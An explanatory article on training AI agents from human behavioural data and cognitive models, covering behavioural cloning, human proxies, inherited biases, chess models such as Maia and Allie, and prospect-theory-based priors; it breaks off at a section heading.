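# Training AI agents on human behaviour and cognitive models: benefits, limits and inherited biases

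## Why train machines on human behaviour

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes a situation, acts, and affects what happens next. Chess engines and the software that steers driverless cars are both agents. Many agents learn without human involvement. Others learn partly or wholly from records of what people chose or from psychological theories of how people choose. The usual reason is that these agents will have to work beside people, who find it easier to work with a partner whose next move they can guess. But people make mistakes, and the records contain those mistakes along with the skill. Designers therefore have to work out which parts of human behaviour an agent needs in order to work with people, and which parts are only errors.

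### A robot in a small kitchen

Suppose a robot takes Ben's place in the kitchen where he and Ana used to cook dinner together every night. The kitchen has one stove, one sink and barely enough room for two. Ana and Ben hardly spoke while they cooked. Ben put a pan on when he saw Ana's chopping board filling up, and each moved aside when the other was carrying something hot.

The robot's *policy* is the rule by which it picks its next action. For each situation (board full, stove free, Ana at the sink), it gives every available action a probability, perhaps 70 per cent to lighting the stove, 20 to fetching a plate and 10 to waiting. The robot's *reward* is the number that training maximises over time. The designers might award ten points for each finished dish and deduct one for every minute and fifty for a burnt hand. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error on that number.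 The robot acts and receives points, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to high totals more probable. The reward can come at every step, but Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022) note in *Modeling Human Behavior*, their survey of the field, that it can also come only once, at the end.

Learning this way takes far more dinners than Ana would sit through, so designers train the robot in simulation, where something has to play Ana. The easiest choice is another copy of the robot. Training an agent with copies of itself as partners or opponents is called *self-play*. Learning without human data has produced superhuman play in competitive games, but in a shared kitchen two copies can settle on any convention that scores well, for instance that a plate on the left-hand counter means "take the rice off the heat". Ana doesn't know this convention, so she puts the plate back in the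 cupboard and the rice burns. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that agents trained with ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning collaborate poorly with people.

*Imitation learning* covers methods that reproduce observed behaviour. The oldest is *behavioural cloning*, which *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) describes as reducing imitation to ordinary supervised learning. Designers train a policy to predict the action a person took in each situation.

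A *cognitive model* is built from a theory of how people decide, rather than from recordings of them, and is written as equations or as a program that predicts choices. In a cognitive model of Ana, she might estimate how long each dish will take, start the slowest one first, and underestimate the times by about a fifth. This underestimation is a *cognitive bias*, an error that people repeatedly make in the same direction.

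### Three uses of human data

Suppose somebody has filmed a few hundred couples cooking. The robot's designers can put the film to use in three quite different ways.

Engineers can use film of people cooking to train a robot to copy what the cooks did, so nobody has to write down what counts as a good dinner. Nothing in this training pushes the robot to cook better than the people on the film.

They can also use the film to build a simulated partner. Copying Ana's behaviour produces an imitation of her, called a *human proxy*. The robot practises with the proxy by reinforcement learning until it finds a *best response*, the policy that earns the most reward with that particular partner. The robot may end up cooking unlike anyone on the film, because the human data was used to build its partner. Hu and colleagues call this method the canonical way to get an agent that works well with people,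 but they also describe how it goes wrong. A proxy's behaviour makes sense only in situations like the recorded ones, and reinforcement learning can find strange actions that draw a useful reaction from the proxy but only confuse a real partner.

The remaining use of the film is to train an *anchor policy*. The designers then train the robot on reward but penalise it for moving away from that policy. They commonly measure the distance with the *KL divergence*, which is how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. A heavy penalty keeps the robot almost a copy of the anchor policy, while under a light one human habit matters mostly when options earn equal reward. For example, if a plate is worth the same number of points on either counter, the robot puts it where people put it.

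These uses can be combined. Hu and colleagues used all three for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They cloned human players, trained a best response to an improved version of the clone, and kept that best response close to the original clone during training. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), also on Hanabi, creates simulated human players by cloning, then trains them further on reward under a KL penalty so that they play more reliably without losing their human style.

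Explicit rules can also take the place of the film. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built for a game in which two players herd animals into a pen. One agent followed a few rules that researchers had worked out by watching people herd. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with the first agent as its partner.

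### Human-like is not the same as human-compatible

Designers hope for a robot that Ana can predict, coordinate with and eventually trust. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. People collaborate by simulating in their heads what the others will do next. A partner that behaves in familiar ways is easier to simulate and takes less mental effort to work with.

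That argument joins two properties. An agent is *human-like* if it acts as people act, which one can measure by how well its actions match or predict theirs. Ying and colleagues set a demanding standard, requiring a human-like system to share people's patterns of error and uncertainty as well as their correct answers, whereas a "human-level" system only has to equal their accuracy. An agent is *human-compatible* if it achieves good results together with people, whether or not it acts as they do. The hope is that making agents human-like will also make them human-compatible, and often it might. But suppose Ana and Ben meet at the narrow end of the kitchen, and both step forward, stop, apologise and step forward again. A faithful copy of Ben would do the same every evening. A robot that clearly stood still until Ana had passed would be easier to live with, even though it would act less like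 Ben.

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar case, with a pedestrian and a car at a simulated crossing. In the smoothest encounters between two people, one kept a steady speed and yielded while the other went through. In poor ones, both sped up and then both braked. The researchers compared good encounters with bad ones and drew out three principles: the outcome should become clear early, one side should claim priority while the other yields, and both should recognise who has the advantage. An agent trained with these principles, playing with people, reached a total score 43 per cent above that of people playing with one another. The score comes from a simplified game with its own points system, so the figure does not carry over to real streets. The study is still a very strong example of an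 agent having one of the two properties without the other. The agent's principles came from 3,456 recorded human encounters, but it did better than the people in them because the researchers had separated the successes from the failures, which plain copying does not do.

More than a decade earlier, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) had drawn a related distinction in robotics. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* separated motion that an observer expects from motion that reveals the robot's goal, and found that the two can conflict. Suppose a robot is reaching for salt that stands next to sugar on a shelf. If Ana knows the robot's goal, she expects its arm to move straight to the salt. If she does not, a straight reach leaves her guessing until the last moment, while an exaggerated swing to the salt's side is less natural but tells her sooner. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for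 Human Interaction* (2026) points out that a robot can make its goal obvious and still startle people with jitter or a sudden change of plan. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), earlier studies had found that goal-revealing motion can raise people's trust and comfort. If so, some of the trust that designers hope to gain by making robots resemble people may come from making the robots' goals clear.

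There is also evidence that an agent's human-likeness can affect its human partner's behaviour less than one might expect. In the herding game, the rule-following agent behaved most like a person and the self-play agent least. Yet people took similar paths whichever agent they were paired with, and their choices of animal differed only in the trials with the most animals. Even those trials had only five animals, which left little room for choices to diverge.

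### Random error and shared error

Hu and colleagues note that datasets of human behaviour often contain poor decisions and outright mistakes, and that behavioural cloning performs worse when trained on them. Ying and colleagues say that reproducing human error patterns may be counterproductive where a task has a correct answer. How much harm the mistakes do depends on what kind they are.

Suppose a soup needs 10 grams of salt. Ana puts in 7 grams one night and 13 the next, averaging 10 over the year. Ben puts in 7 grams every time. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, interviewed by Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, calls the average of the errors *bias* and their variability *noise*, and says that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Ana has no bias and a noise of 3, while Ben has a bias of 3 and no noise. Both have a mean squared error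 of 9, so by this measure they are equally inaccurate.

Ana's records are better training data than Ben's. A machine that learns the average amount from Ana's records settles on 10 grams, which is better than the amount she uses on either night. From Ben's records it settles on 7. Adding records from a thousand more cooks with Ben's habit would not correct this and would only make 7 look more certain.

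A model of a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied 29 clinical psychologists who had judged patients from test scores. He fitted a simple weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses. On average, the formula was slightly more accurate than the psychologist it imitated, with a correlation of .31 with the true diagnosis against .28. Goldberg's explanation is that the formula keeps the judge's strategy but removes the inconsistency caused by boredom and fatigue. When he pooled all 29 psychologists into one average judge, the formula was no longer more accurate, which would fit with pooling having already cancelled most of the noise. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe a similar "clean-up effect" in a flight simulator, where an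 autopilot cloned from a pilot's recorded actions flew very smoothly because the learning program had removed his stray corrections.

Cloning human behaviour does not reliably remove the noise in it. A policy that always takes the most probable action removes much of the noise, but one that draws actions as often as people took them reproduces it. Clones can also fall short for other reasons. Hu and colleagues report that a cloned policy often plays worse than the average of the people it learned from.

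Not all variation is error. Kahneman defines noise as *unwanted* variability, which excludes differences of taste, such as Ana liking her soup saltier than Ben does. Bain and Sammut describe building a separate autopilot for each pilot because pilots flew the same plan in different ways, some holding altitude with the throttle and others with the elevators. Averaging several workable methods can produce one that does not work. For example, if half the couples on the film pass each other on the left and half on the right, averaging their paths would make them collide.

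Shared errors are the harder problem, because nothing in the data marks them as errors. The records look the same whether a cook misjudges the salt or likes mild soup. To correct Ben's 7 grams, a designer needs something from outside the data: a reward that depends on how the soup tastes, a theory of why people undersalt, or knowledge of what Ben was aiming for.

Whether a shared error does harm also depends on how the human behaviour is used. Suppose nearly everybody on the film starts the rice too late. A robot that copies them starts it late too. A robot anchored to them is biased towards starting late, and the reward for a punctual dinner has to overcome that bias. But a robot that practises with a simulated Ana benefits from her lateness, because it can learn to put the water on before she thinks of it. A simulation without the bias would prepare the robot less well for the real Ana.

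### From theories of choice to trained agents

In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) trace formal models of human decision-making back almost 300 years. They judge each model as an engineer would, by whether it is general enough to apply in new situations and accurate about what people do in them. In their account, the field has tended to improve one of these qualities by sacrificing the other.

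Expected utility theory was the general theory. It gives each outcome a numerical value and has a rational person choose the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Given what Ana values, it can predict her choices in any kitchen. But from the 1970s, Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented how people's choices violate the theory, which led to a long list of mental shortcuts and the biases that follow from them. Each entry might describe its own situation well, but it was hard to know which would apply in a new one. Some researchers developed equations to describe these violations, the best known being prospect theory.

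Engineers also turned to human data because some skilled people could not explain what they did, so researchers recorded them instead. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, gives the example of dockside cranes, which some operators handled better than any automatic system without being able to say how. Sammut credits the first demonstration of behavioural cloning to Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie, who applied it to balancing a pole in 1990.

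Ho and Griffiths describe how these lines of work later converged. Psychology can supply a *forward model*, which predicts actions from a person's goals and beliefs, and an *inverse model*, which infers goals from actions. People also infer goals from the actions they see around them, including those of robots, and work on goal-revealing motion makes use of this. With large datasets of human choices, machine learning has predicted some decisions better than older theories did, but psychological theory still helps, especially when data are scarce.

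Their survey also covers *resource rationality*, the proposal that people make good use of limited time and attention. This complicates the idea of human error. Ana takes the same pan every night without comparing all five, and sometimes it is the wrong one, but comparing them every night would take more time and attention than it saved. On this view, some biases result from sensible shortcuts. A machine with more computing power doesn't need to share those biases, although it may still need to expect them from Ana.

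Ho and Griffiths wrote in 2021 that engineers had no unified model of human decisions to use, and researchers have mostly continued with partial ones. One setting for this work is a cooking video game, in which *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) tested its agent with cloned partners and then with real people. Language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, but they do not always behave as people do. Yang and colleagues tested five of them, mostly the lighter versions their makers offer, in a game about getting across a crossing first. Given only a neutral description of the game, three of the five created a higher risk of collision than people did and were no more likely to cross first.

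## Copying human choices directly

Behavioural cloning needs only records of what people did, not a reward or a theory of why they did it. Those records contain errors as well as skill, and what happens to the errors depends largely on how the designers use the trained policy.

### From records to a policy

Suppose the robot's designers have film of 100 cooks at the moment when a pot of rice boils over. Seventy turn the heat down, which is the right thing to do. Ten stir the rice, ten pour in cold water and ten press down the lid. Each record pairs a situation with an action. Training adjusts the policy to make a penalty, the *cross-entropy loss*, as small as possible:

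L = −(1/N) Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here N is the number of records, sᵢ is the situation in record i, aᵢ is the person's action, and p(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the policy gives to that action. The penalty for a record is zero if this probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.36 for a probability of 0.7 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01.

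Over all 100 cooks, the penalty pushes the policy towards the proportions on the film, and the calculation doesn't mark any of the four actions as correct. A policy that gives 0.7 to turning the heat down and 0.1 to each mistake has an average loss of 0.94, the lowest possible. A more confident policy, with 0.99 on turning the heat down, has a loss of 1.72 because it gives very low probability to what the other thirty cooks did. A less confident one, with 0.5, has a loss of 1.02.

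Real records seldom contain the same situation 100 times, so the policy is usually a neural network, which learns to treat similar situations alike. Chess is the best place to test this because people have played billions of recorded games online, strong programs can judge the quality of every move, and each player has a rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four.

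*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of nine networks trained on human chess games from Lichess. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one narrow rating band, the lowest starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. The training data excluded the fastest games and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock, since hurried players often move almost at random.

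A clone copies whatever is in its training records, so the choice of records matters. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, examined Lichess games by players rated above 3000 and found that 76 to 98 per cent of the moves in the raw data came from declared chess programs or from accounts the site had flagged for breaking its terms. A model trained on the unfiltered games would have learned mostly from machines.

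Designers can clone more than the choice of action. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built a model called Allie, which gives a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves and to resigning. Its loss has three parts for every move:

−log p(move) + (predicted time − actual time)² + (predicted result − actual result)²

Allie also learned how long people think and who usually wins from a given position. Its predicted thinking times correlated at 0.70 with the real ones. It resigned in 86 per cent of the positions where the human player had resigned, and in only 0.1 per cent of those where the player had carried on.

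### Sampling or taking the most likely action

After training, the designers must decide how the robot uses the policy's probabilities to choose an action. It can *sample*, drawing an action at random according to those probabilities, or always take the most likely one.

In the rice example, 70 per cent of the cooks made the right choice, which was to turn the heat down. A robot that always takes the most likely action turns the heat down every time, so it is always right. A robot that samples from the cooks' choices is right 70 per cent of the time and makes each mistake as often as they did.

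Suppose instead that 70 of the cooks stir the rice, as their parents did, and the other 30 correctly turn the heat down. The policy gives stirring a probability of 0.7. The robot that takes the most likely action stirs every time and is always wrong, while the sampling robot is wrong 70 per cent of the time. Sampling reproduces the human error rate in both kitchens, whereas taking the most likely action removes the scattered mistakes in the first kitchen but repeats the shared mistake every time in the second.

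Even if most people choose wrongly, the right action is still the most likely one as long as it is more common than any single mistake. If 40 out of 100 cooks get it right and the other 60 split evenly between six mistakes, only 10 cooks make each mistake.

Designers can also choose something in between by adjusting the *temperature*, τ. They raise every probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to add up to one. At τ = 1, nothing changes. At τ = 0.5, the first kitchen's 0.7 becomes 0.94. As τ approaches zero, the robot takes the most likely action almost every time.

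It is not obvious which of these robots is more human-like. Suppose a new cook from the same population as the first 100 faces the boiling pot. The robot that always turns the heat down has a 70 per cent chance of matching the cook. The sampling robot has only a 52 per cent chance (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), even though its behaviour over many evenings is much more like the group's. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) measured the same gap in chess. Allie's most likely move matched the human one in 56.4 per cent of positions from fast games, while a move sampled from its policy would have matched in 44.1 per cent. Most published figures for human-likeness use the most likely move, so they measure how well a model predicts one person's next action. A model can score well on them without making mistakes as often as people do.

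### Learners that outplay their teachers

If people's scattered mistakes cancel out, an agent trained to copy those people should sometimes be better than all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this can happen and then tested it in chess.

Their argument starts from what the loss does. If k teachers contribute equally to the records, the policy with the lowest loss is the average of their policies:

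p(a | s) = (1/k) Σ pⱼ(a | s)

An agent that samples from the average of its teachers' choice probabilities at a temperature of 1 gets the teachers' average reward, so it cannot beat the best teacher. At a low temperature, it mostly picks the option with the highest average probability. This works something like a vote, and it can outperform every individual teacher.

Suppose Ana knows everything about rice and guesses at random about sauces, Ben is the opposite, and each decision has four options. On rice, Ana is always right and Ben is right a quarter of the time, so the average of their policies gives a probability of 0.625 to the right option and 0.125 to each wrong one. The same is true for sauces. If half of all decisions concern rice, Ana and Ben are each right 62.5 per cent of the time, and so is a robot that samples from the average policy. A robot that always takes the most likely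 action under that policy is right every time. The researchers proved that a low temperature also helps with a single teacher who knows the right answer but sometimes acts at random.

Chess networks trained on Lichess games from players rated only up to 1000, or only up to 1300, both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature close to zero. The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points a move compared with sampling, but in some positions the gain was over five points. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

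The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers suggest that these players were too alike. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in its data varied less than those in the lower-rated sets. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who slips often, but much of the gap between 1500 and 2000 may be knowledge that nearly everyone at 1500 lacks. If so, no vote among 1500 players can supply it. When a model does surpass the players it learned from, the researchers attribute this to the removal of noise and say it gives no evidence of new solutions that human experts could not find. Goldberg's formulas also beat the psychologists they imitated largely by removing noise.

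Allie's games against people show the same limit at a higher level of play. Two versions were set to play at about the level of their opponents, who were rated about 2500. The version that sampled its moves performed like a player rated 2136, while the version that always took its most likely move performed like one rated 2260. Always taking the most likely move therefore made up roughly a third of the shortfall.

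### How small departures grow

The rice example treats each decision separately, but in a real kitchen each action changes what the robot faces next. Suppose it puts a pan down slightly further back than any cook on the film did. Its next reach starts from a position that the film doesn't cover, so the policy has to extrapolate, and a poor choice moves the arm even further from the positions on film. Researchers call this *compounding error*. Using skilled cooks can make it worse, because they rarely get into such positions and so the film hardly shows how to recover from them.

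The size of the problem depends on whether the robot can recover. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance at each step of departing from what a person would do. If it always recovers at once, a dinner that takes 20 steps contains 0.2 bad steps on average. If it never recovers, every step after the first departure is also bad, and the average is about 2. For a dinner of 40 steps, the averages are 0.4 and about 7, so doubling the length of the task doubles the bad steps if the robot always recovers and nearly quadruples them if it never does. Most clones fall between these two cases.

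A chess clone spends most of its time in positions it has not seen before. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that most positions between roughly the sixteenth move and the endgame occurred only once in their data. These positions still resemble others that people have reached, and the greater risk is in positions that don't. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested Allie on such positions, using games made up of random legal moves. Allie's top choice was always legal in human games and was legal 99.9 per cent of the time in the random ones. In random positions where the king was under attack, which leaves few legal replies, the figure fell to 96.6 per cent. Allie had learned the rules well enough to follow them almost anywhere, but the test did not measure whether its moves were sensible, which is a much higher standard.

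The live games give a less certain hint of compounding error. Many people who played Allie complained that it blundered late in the game, but on recorded games between people, its predictions became more accurate towards the end. Both could be true, because the test on recorded games puts Allie back into a human position before every move, while in a live game it must continue from positions its own moves helped create. Compounding error would produce this pattern, but sampling might too, since even a model that predicts people well will occasionally draw a terrible move, and late in a game there is less time to recover from it. The players also knew they were facing a program, which may have affected what they noticed.

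A common remedy is to let the clone act, ask people what they would do in the situations it gets into, and add their answers to the training data. This takes more work than collecting old games or film, because people have to supply new answers.

### How closely chess models match people

Before Maia, the usual way to give people a beatable computer opponent was to take a very strong program and limit how many moves ahead it could look. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether this also made the program play more like a person. They took 15 versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and counted how often each chose the move a person had played. The versions matched between 33 and 41 per cent of human moves, and all matched strong players more often than weak ones, so limiting the program made it easier to beat but did not make it play like a beginner. Leela, a program that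 learned by self-play, matched up to 46 per cent of human moves, but each of its versions matched players of all levels about equally well.

The Maia networks matched up to 52.9 per cent of human players' moves. Each did best on players with ratings close to those in its training data, so a designer could choose a network to imitate a particular level of skill. But because the nine networks were trained separately, their predictions were not always consistent across skill levels. One network might predict that players at its level would find a move, the next that slightly better players would miss it, and the one after that might predict that players would find it again.

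*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. It matched 53.3 per cent of moves in the paper's test, against 51.4 per cent for the best single Maia network. Consistency across ratings improved more. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in about 27 per cent of positions, compared with about 1 per cent for the original networks. A teaching program would need this consistency because it has to work out what a player at one level must learn to reach the next.

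*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) then presented Maia-3, a network that represents the board as 64 squares and learns how they relate to one another in each position, such as which ones lie on the same diagonal. It also takes the previous seven positions as input, which made its predictions more accurate. People's earlier moves give clues to their plans, even though the rules of chess make most of that history irrelevant to the best move. The table compares the models on the same 884,049 positions from fast games.

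| Model | Size (parameters) | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (nine networks) | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess, matched people's moves more often than Maia-2 did. Maia-3 outperformed the larger Allie, so its design evidently mattered more than its size.

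Maia-3 scored 57.1 per cent, but no model could reach 100 per cent because, as Tang and colleagues point out, even one player will not always choose the same move in the same position. Nobody knows the highest possible score, so it is hard to say how much of the shortfall is human behaviour that Maia-3 still misses and how much is unpredictable.

### Search and the moves of strong players

Strong chess programs *search*, which means they work through possible moves and replies before choosing. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding even a little search to Maia lowered its match with human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Without search, Maia plays the move that looks most natural to players of a given level. With search, it rejects that move if a flaw shows up several moves later. Players rated between 1100 and 1900 often miss the flaw and play the move anyway, so search makes Maia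 worse at predicting them.

Stronger players see more of these flaws. Adding search made Allie better at predicting the moves of players rated 2300 and above, though it raised accuracy across all ratings by only 0.2 percentage points. The search was guided by Allie's predictions of human moves and results, an early form of keeping search close to human play. It examined more possibilities where Allie predicted that a person would think for longer. Search also raised Allie's performance rating against opponents rated about 2500 from 2136 to 2528, which closed the gap in playing strength.

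Carlson's work shows most clearly what pure copying misses about the strongest players. His system, Matilda, takes the sixteen moves Maia-3 ranks as most likely, has Stockfish evaluate each one, and learns to re-rank them to match what people played. In fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised the share of human moves matched from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. Maia-3's sixteen candidates almost always included the move the player chose, so the difficulty lay in ranking them. The engine's evaluations helped most when Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw that the human player had avoided. In a smaller comparison, Carlson trained the same system on the same games with and without the evaluations, and most of the improvement disappeared without them. The sample included only 105 players rated above 3000, but 91 per cent of them became easier to predict. For players rated between 2500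 and 2800, Matilda improved only slightly on Maia-3.

A model trained to copy human chess moves can imitate club players well without calculating ahead, but not the best players. It learns which moves people chose, but not how they ruled out the others. When ruling out moves takes a lot of calculation, the model may have to do some of it itself.

### Predicting human mistakes

A partner that can predict when someone is about to make a mistake is especially useful, but clones copy mistakes less well than the rest of human play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that models matched human moves less often as those moves got worse. Tang and colleagues found the same with Maia-2, although it still predicted bad moves better than its predecessors did. A position may have only one or two good moves and a dozen bad ones, so even a model that correctly predicts an error can have trouble predicting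 which bad move the player will choose.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether the next move would be a *blunder*, which they defined as a move that lowers a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They tested it on equal numbers of blunders and other moves, so guessing would be right half the time. Given only the board position, the network was right 67.7 per cent of the time. Adding the players' ratings, the time left on the clock and other details of the game raised this to 71.7 per cent. The specialised network did far better at this task than the move-predicting networks.

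Testing on equal numbers of blunders and other moves makes the network look more useful than it would be in games where blunders are rarer. Suppose only one move in twenty is a blunder, and the network is right 71.7 per cent of the time about both blunders and other moves. Then only about 12 per cent of its warnings would come before an actual blunder, so a robot that interrupted Ana because of them would usually be wrong.

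Groups were easier to predict than individuals. For positions that many players had faced, a larger network predicted whether more than a tenth of them had blundered, and it was right 76.9 per cent of the time, again against a baseline of 50. The researchers suggest that grouping people reduces noise. Some positions therefore reliably lead to blunders, even when nobody can predict which player will make one. For a designer who wants to know where people need help, this kind of prediction may be more useful than a guess about one person's next move.

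### Checking Maia for known human biases

How often a model's moves match human moves is only indirect evidence of whether it has picked up a particular bias. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) looked for specific biases in Maia, which stood in for a human player in a simulated team with Leela. Leela's moves could lead Maia into positions unlike those in its training data, so they wanted to know whether Maia still played like a person there.

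The list of biases comes from a book about good chess moves that people overlook. According to the book, players favour aggressive moves such as captures and checks over quieter ones. They follow rules learned in chess clubs, such as castling and controlling the centre. They also prefer advancing to retreating, and notice moves in the centre more easily than moves at the edges, perhaps because of how the board looks from where they sit.

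The researchers compared the moves Maia and Leela recommended in 10,000 positions where their recommendations differed. Maia chose captures, checks and castling more often than Leela, and moved along the edges of the board less often. But it did not avoid moving backwards.

This is reasonable evidence that Maia kept several human habits in unfamiliar positions. It is weaker evidence of how strong those habits are, because the researchers compared Maia with Leela and not with people. Maia could capture more often than Leela but still more or less often than a human player would. The result for backward moves is just as hard to interpret, because Maia may never have learned the aversion, or Leela may retreat as rarely as Maia for other reasons. The book's claim is also narrower than the test, since it concerns good moves that people fail to see, while the researchers counted all moves of each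 type. A more direct test would take positions in which the best move is a retreat and compare how often people and Maia miss it.

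## Building psychological theories of choice into training

Shoresh and Loewenstein had to test Maia to find out which human biases it had picked up. A cognitive model's biases are written into its equations, so designers can see, adjust or remove them. Designers have used such models to produce training data, simulate users and change the reward an agent learns to maximise. An equation that predicts a person's choices well can still be a poor guide for an agent's own choices, so it matters where in training designers use it.

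### How prospect theory values a gamble

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and extended it in 1992. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss compared with a *reference point*, which is often what they already have. A *value function* turns the size of the gain or loss, x, into how good or bad it feels:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × |x|^0.88 for a loss

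*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives median values of 0.88 for the exponent and 2.25 for the loss multiplier, from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with sums of money. Because the exponent is below 1, each extra pound counts for slightly less, so winning £200 feels only about 1.84 times as good as winning £100. The multiplier makes a loss feel more than twice as bad as an equal gain feels good, an effect called *loss aversion*.

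Suppose Ben offers Ana a coin toss. She wins £150 on heads and loses £100 on tails, so the expected value is 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = +25. Under the value function, the win is worth 82.2 and the loss −129.5:

0.5 × 82.2 − 0.5 × 129.5 ≈ −24

A model of Ana with these numbers rejects the toss and would accept it only if the prize rose above about £251. Loss aversion causes the refusal, because with a loss weight of 1 instead of 2.25, the toss would be worth about +12 and the model would accept it.

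This calculation leaves out the other half of the theory, *probability weighting*. People tend to give extreme outcomes more weight than their probability warrants and middling outcomes less. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) gives the example of a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of paying $100 and a 60 per cent chance of paying $50. Someone might treat these chances as 30 and 50 per cent. The full theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its distorted weight and adds the results.

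### Pretraining on a theory's predictions

Prospect theory, the most famous theory of risky choice, is not the most accurate. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) compared it with a model named BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). In BEAST, people estimate the average payoff of each gamble and adjust the estimate by imagining some outcomes. The imagining can be biased, as people may assume the worst, treat all outcomes as equally likely, notice only whether they would win or lose, or favour the option they are less likely to regret.

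The researchers scored each model by its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a gamble. An error of 0.01 means the predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points. On 48 new problems, BEAST had an error of 0.0100, and the better version of prospect theory had an error of 0.0198.

Plonsky and colleagues also ran an open competition to predict such choices. Of the 20 entries, the only one that used no psychological theory came sixteenth. The winner fed BEAST's predictions, along with the psychological ingredients behind them, into a machine-learning algorithm. But a purely psychological model based on BEAST came second and was not significantly worse, so most of the accuracy came from the theory.

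Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, found a simpler way to combine the two. They generated about 100,000 new pairs of gambles and used BEAST to predict how many people would choose each gamble. They trained a neural network to reproduce those predictions, then continued its training (*fine-tuned* it) on a small set of real human choices. Small adjustments at this stage kept the network from losing what it had learned from BEAST. The researchers call the result a *cognitive model prior* because the theory supplies the network's starting assumptions and the human data corrects them.

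The first test used 90 problems from a 2015 competition, with 30 held back for testing. A similar network trained only on the human data had an error of 0.0739, a typical miss of 27 percentage points. BEAST alone had an error of 0.0099, and the best earlier combination of theory and machine learning had an error of 0.0070. The pretrained network had an error of 0.0053, a typical miss of about 7 percentage points.

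The theory was so useful here because there was so little data. To see what happens with more, Bourgin and colleagues built choices13k, a dataset of 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems, using people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. When they trained on 1 per cent of the available problems, roughly a hundred, pretraining cut the error from 0.039 to 0.016. When they trained on all of them, about ten thousand, the error was 0.00947 without pretraining and 0.00945 with it. With that much data, the network could learn nearly everything useful in BEAST from people's choices, though pretraining still made it learn faster.

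### What more data revealed about the theories

Designers can also build a theory into the structure of a network. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, did this with 9,831 problems from the same large experiment. One of their networks had to value gambles as prospect theory does, by multiplying a value for each outcome by a weight for its probability, but it learned the shapes of the value and weighting curves from the data. It predicted which gamble most people would prefer in 82.3 per cent of problems. A network without this restriction reached 84.8 per cent, and most of its advantage came from allowing one gamble to affect how people saw the other.

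The researchers then built a compromise, a readable model that reached 84.2 per cent. It has two value curves, one with loss aversion and one without, and two ways of weighting probabilities. How it blends them depends on what the two gambles offer. If this is right, people are more loss-averse in some choices than in others, and a robot that always assumed a loss weight of 2.25 for Ana would often mispredict her choices.

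There is a similar result for choices that depend on what another person will do. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network trained on over 90,000 human decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games predicted people's choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. Researchers have also trained more general models, such as Centaur, on choices from many kinds of experiment.

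### Why the networks failed on another dataset

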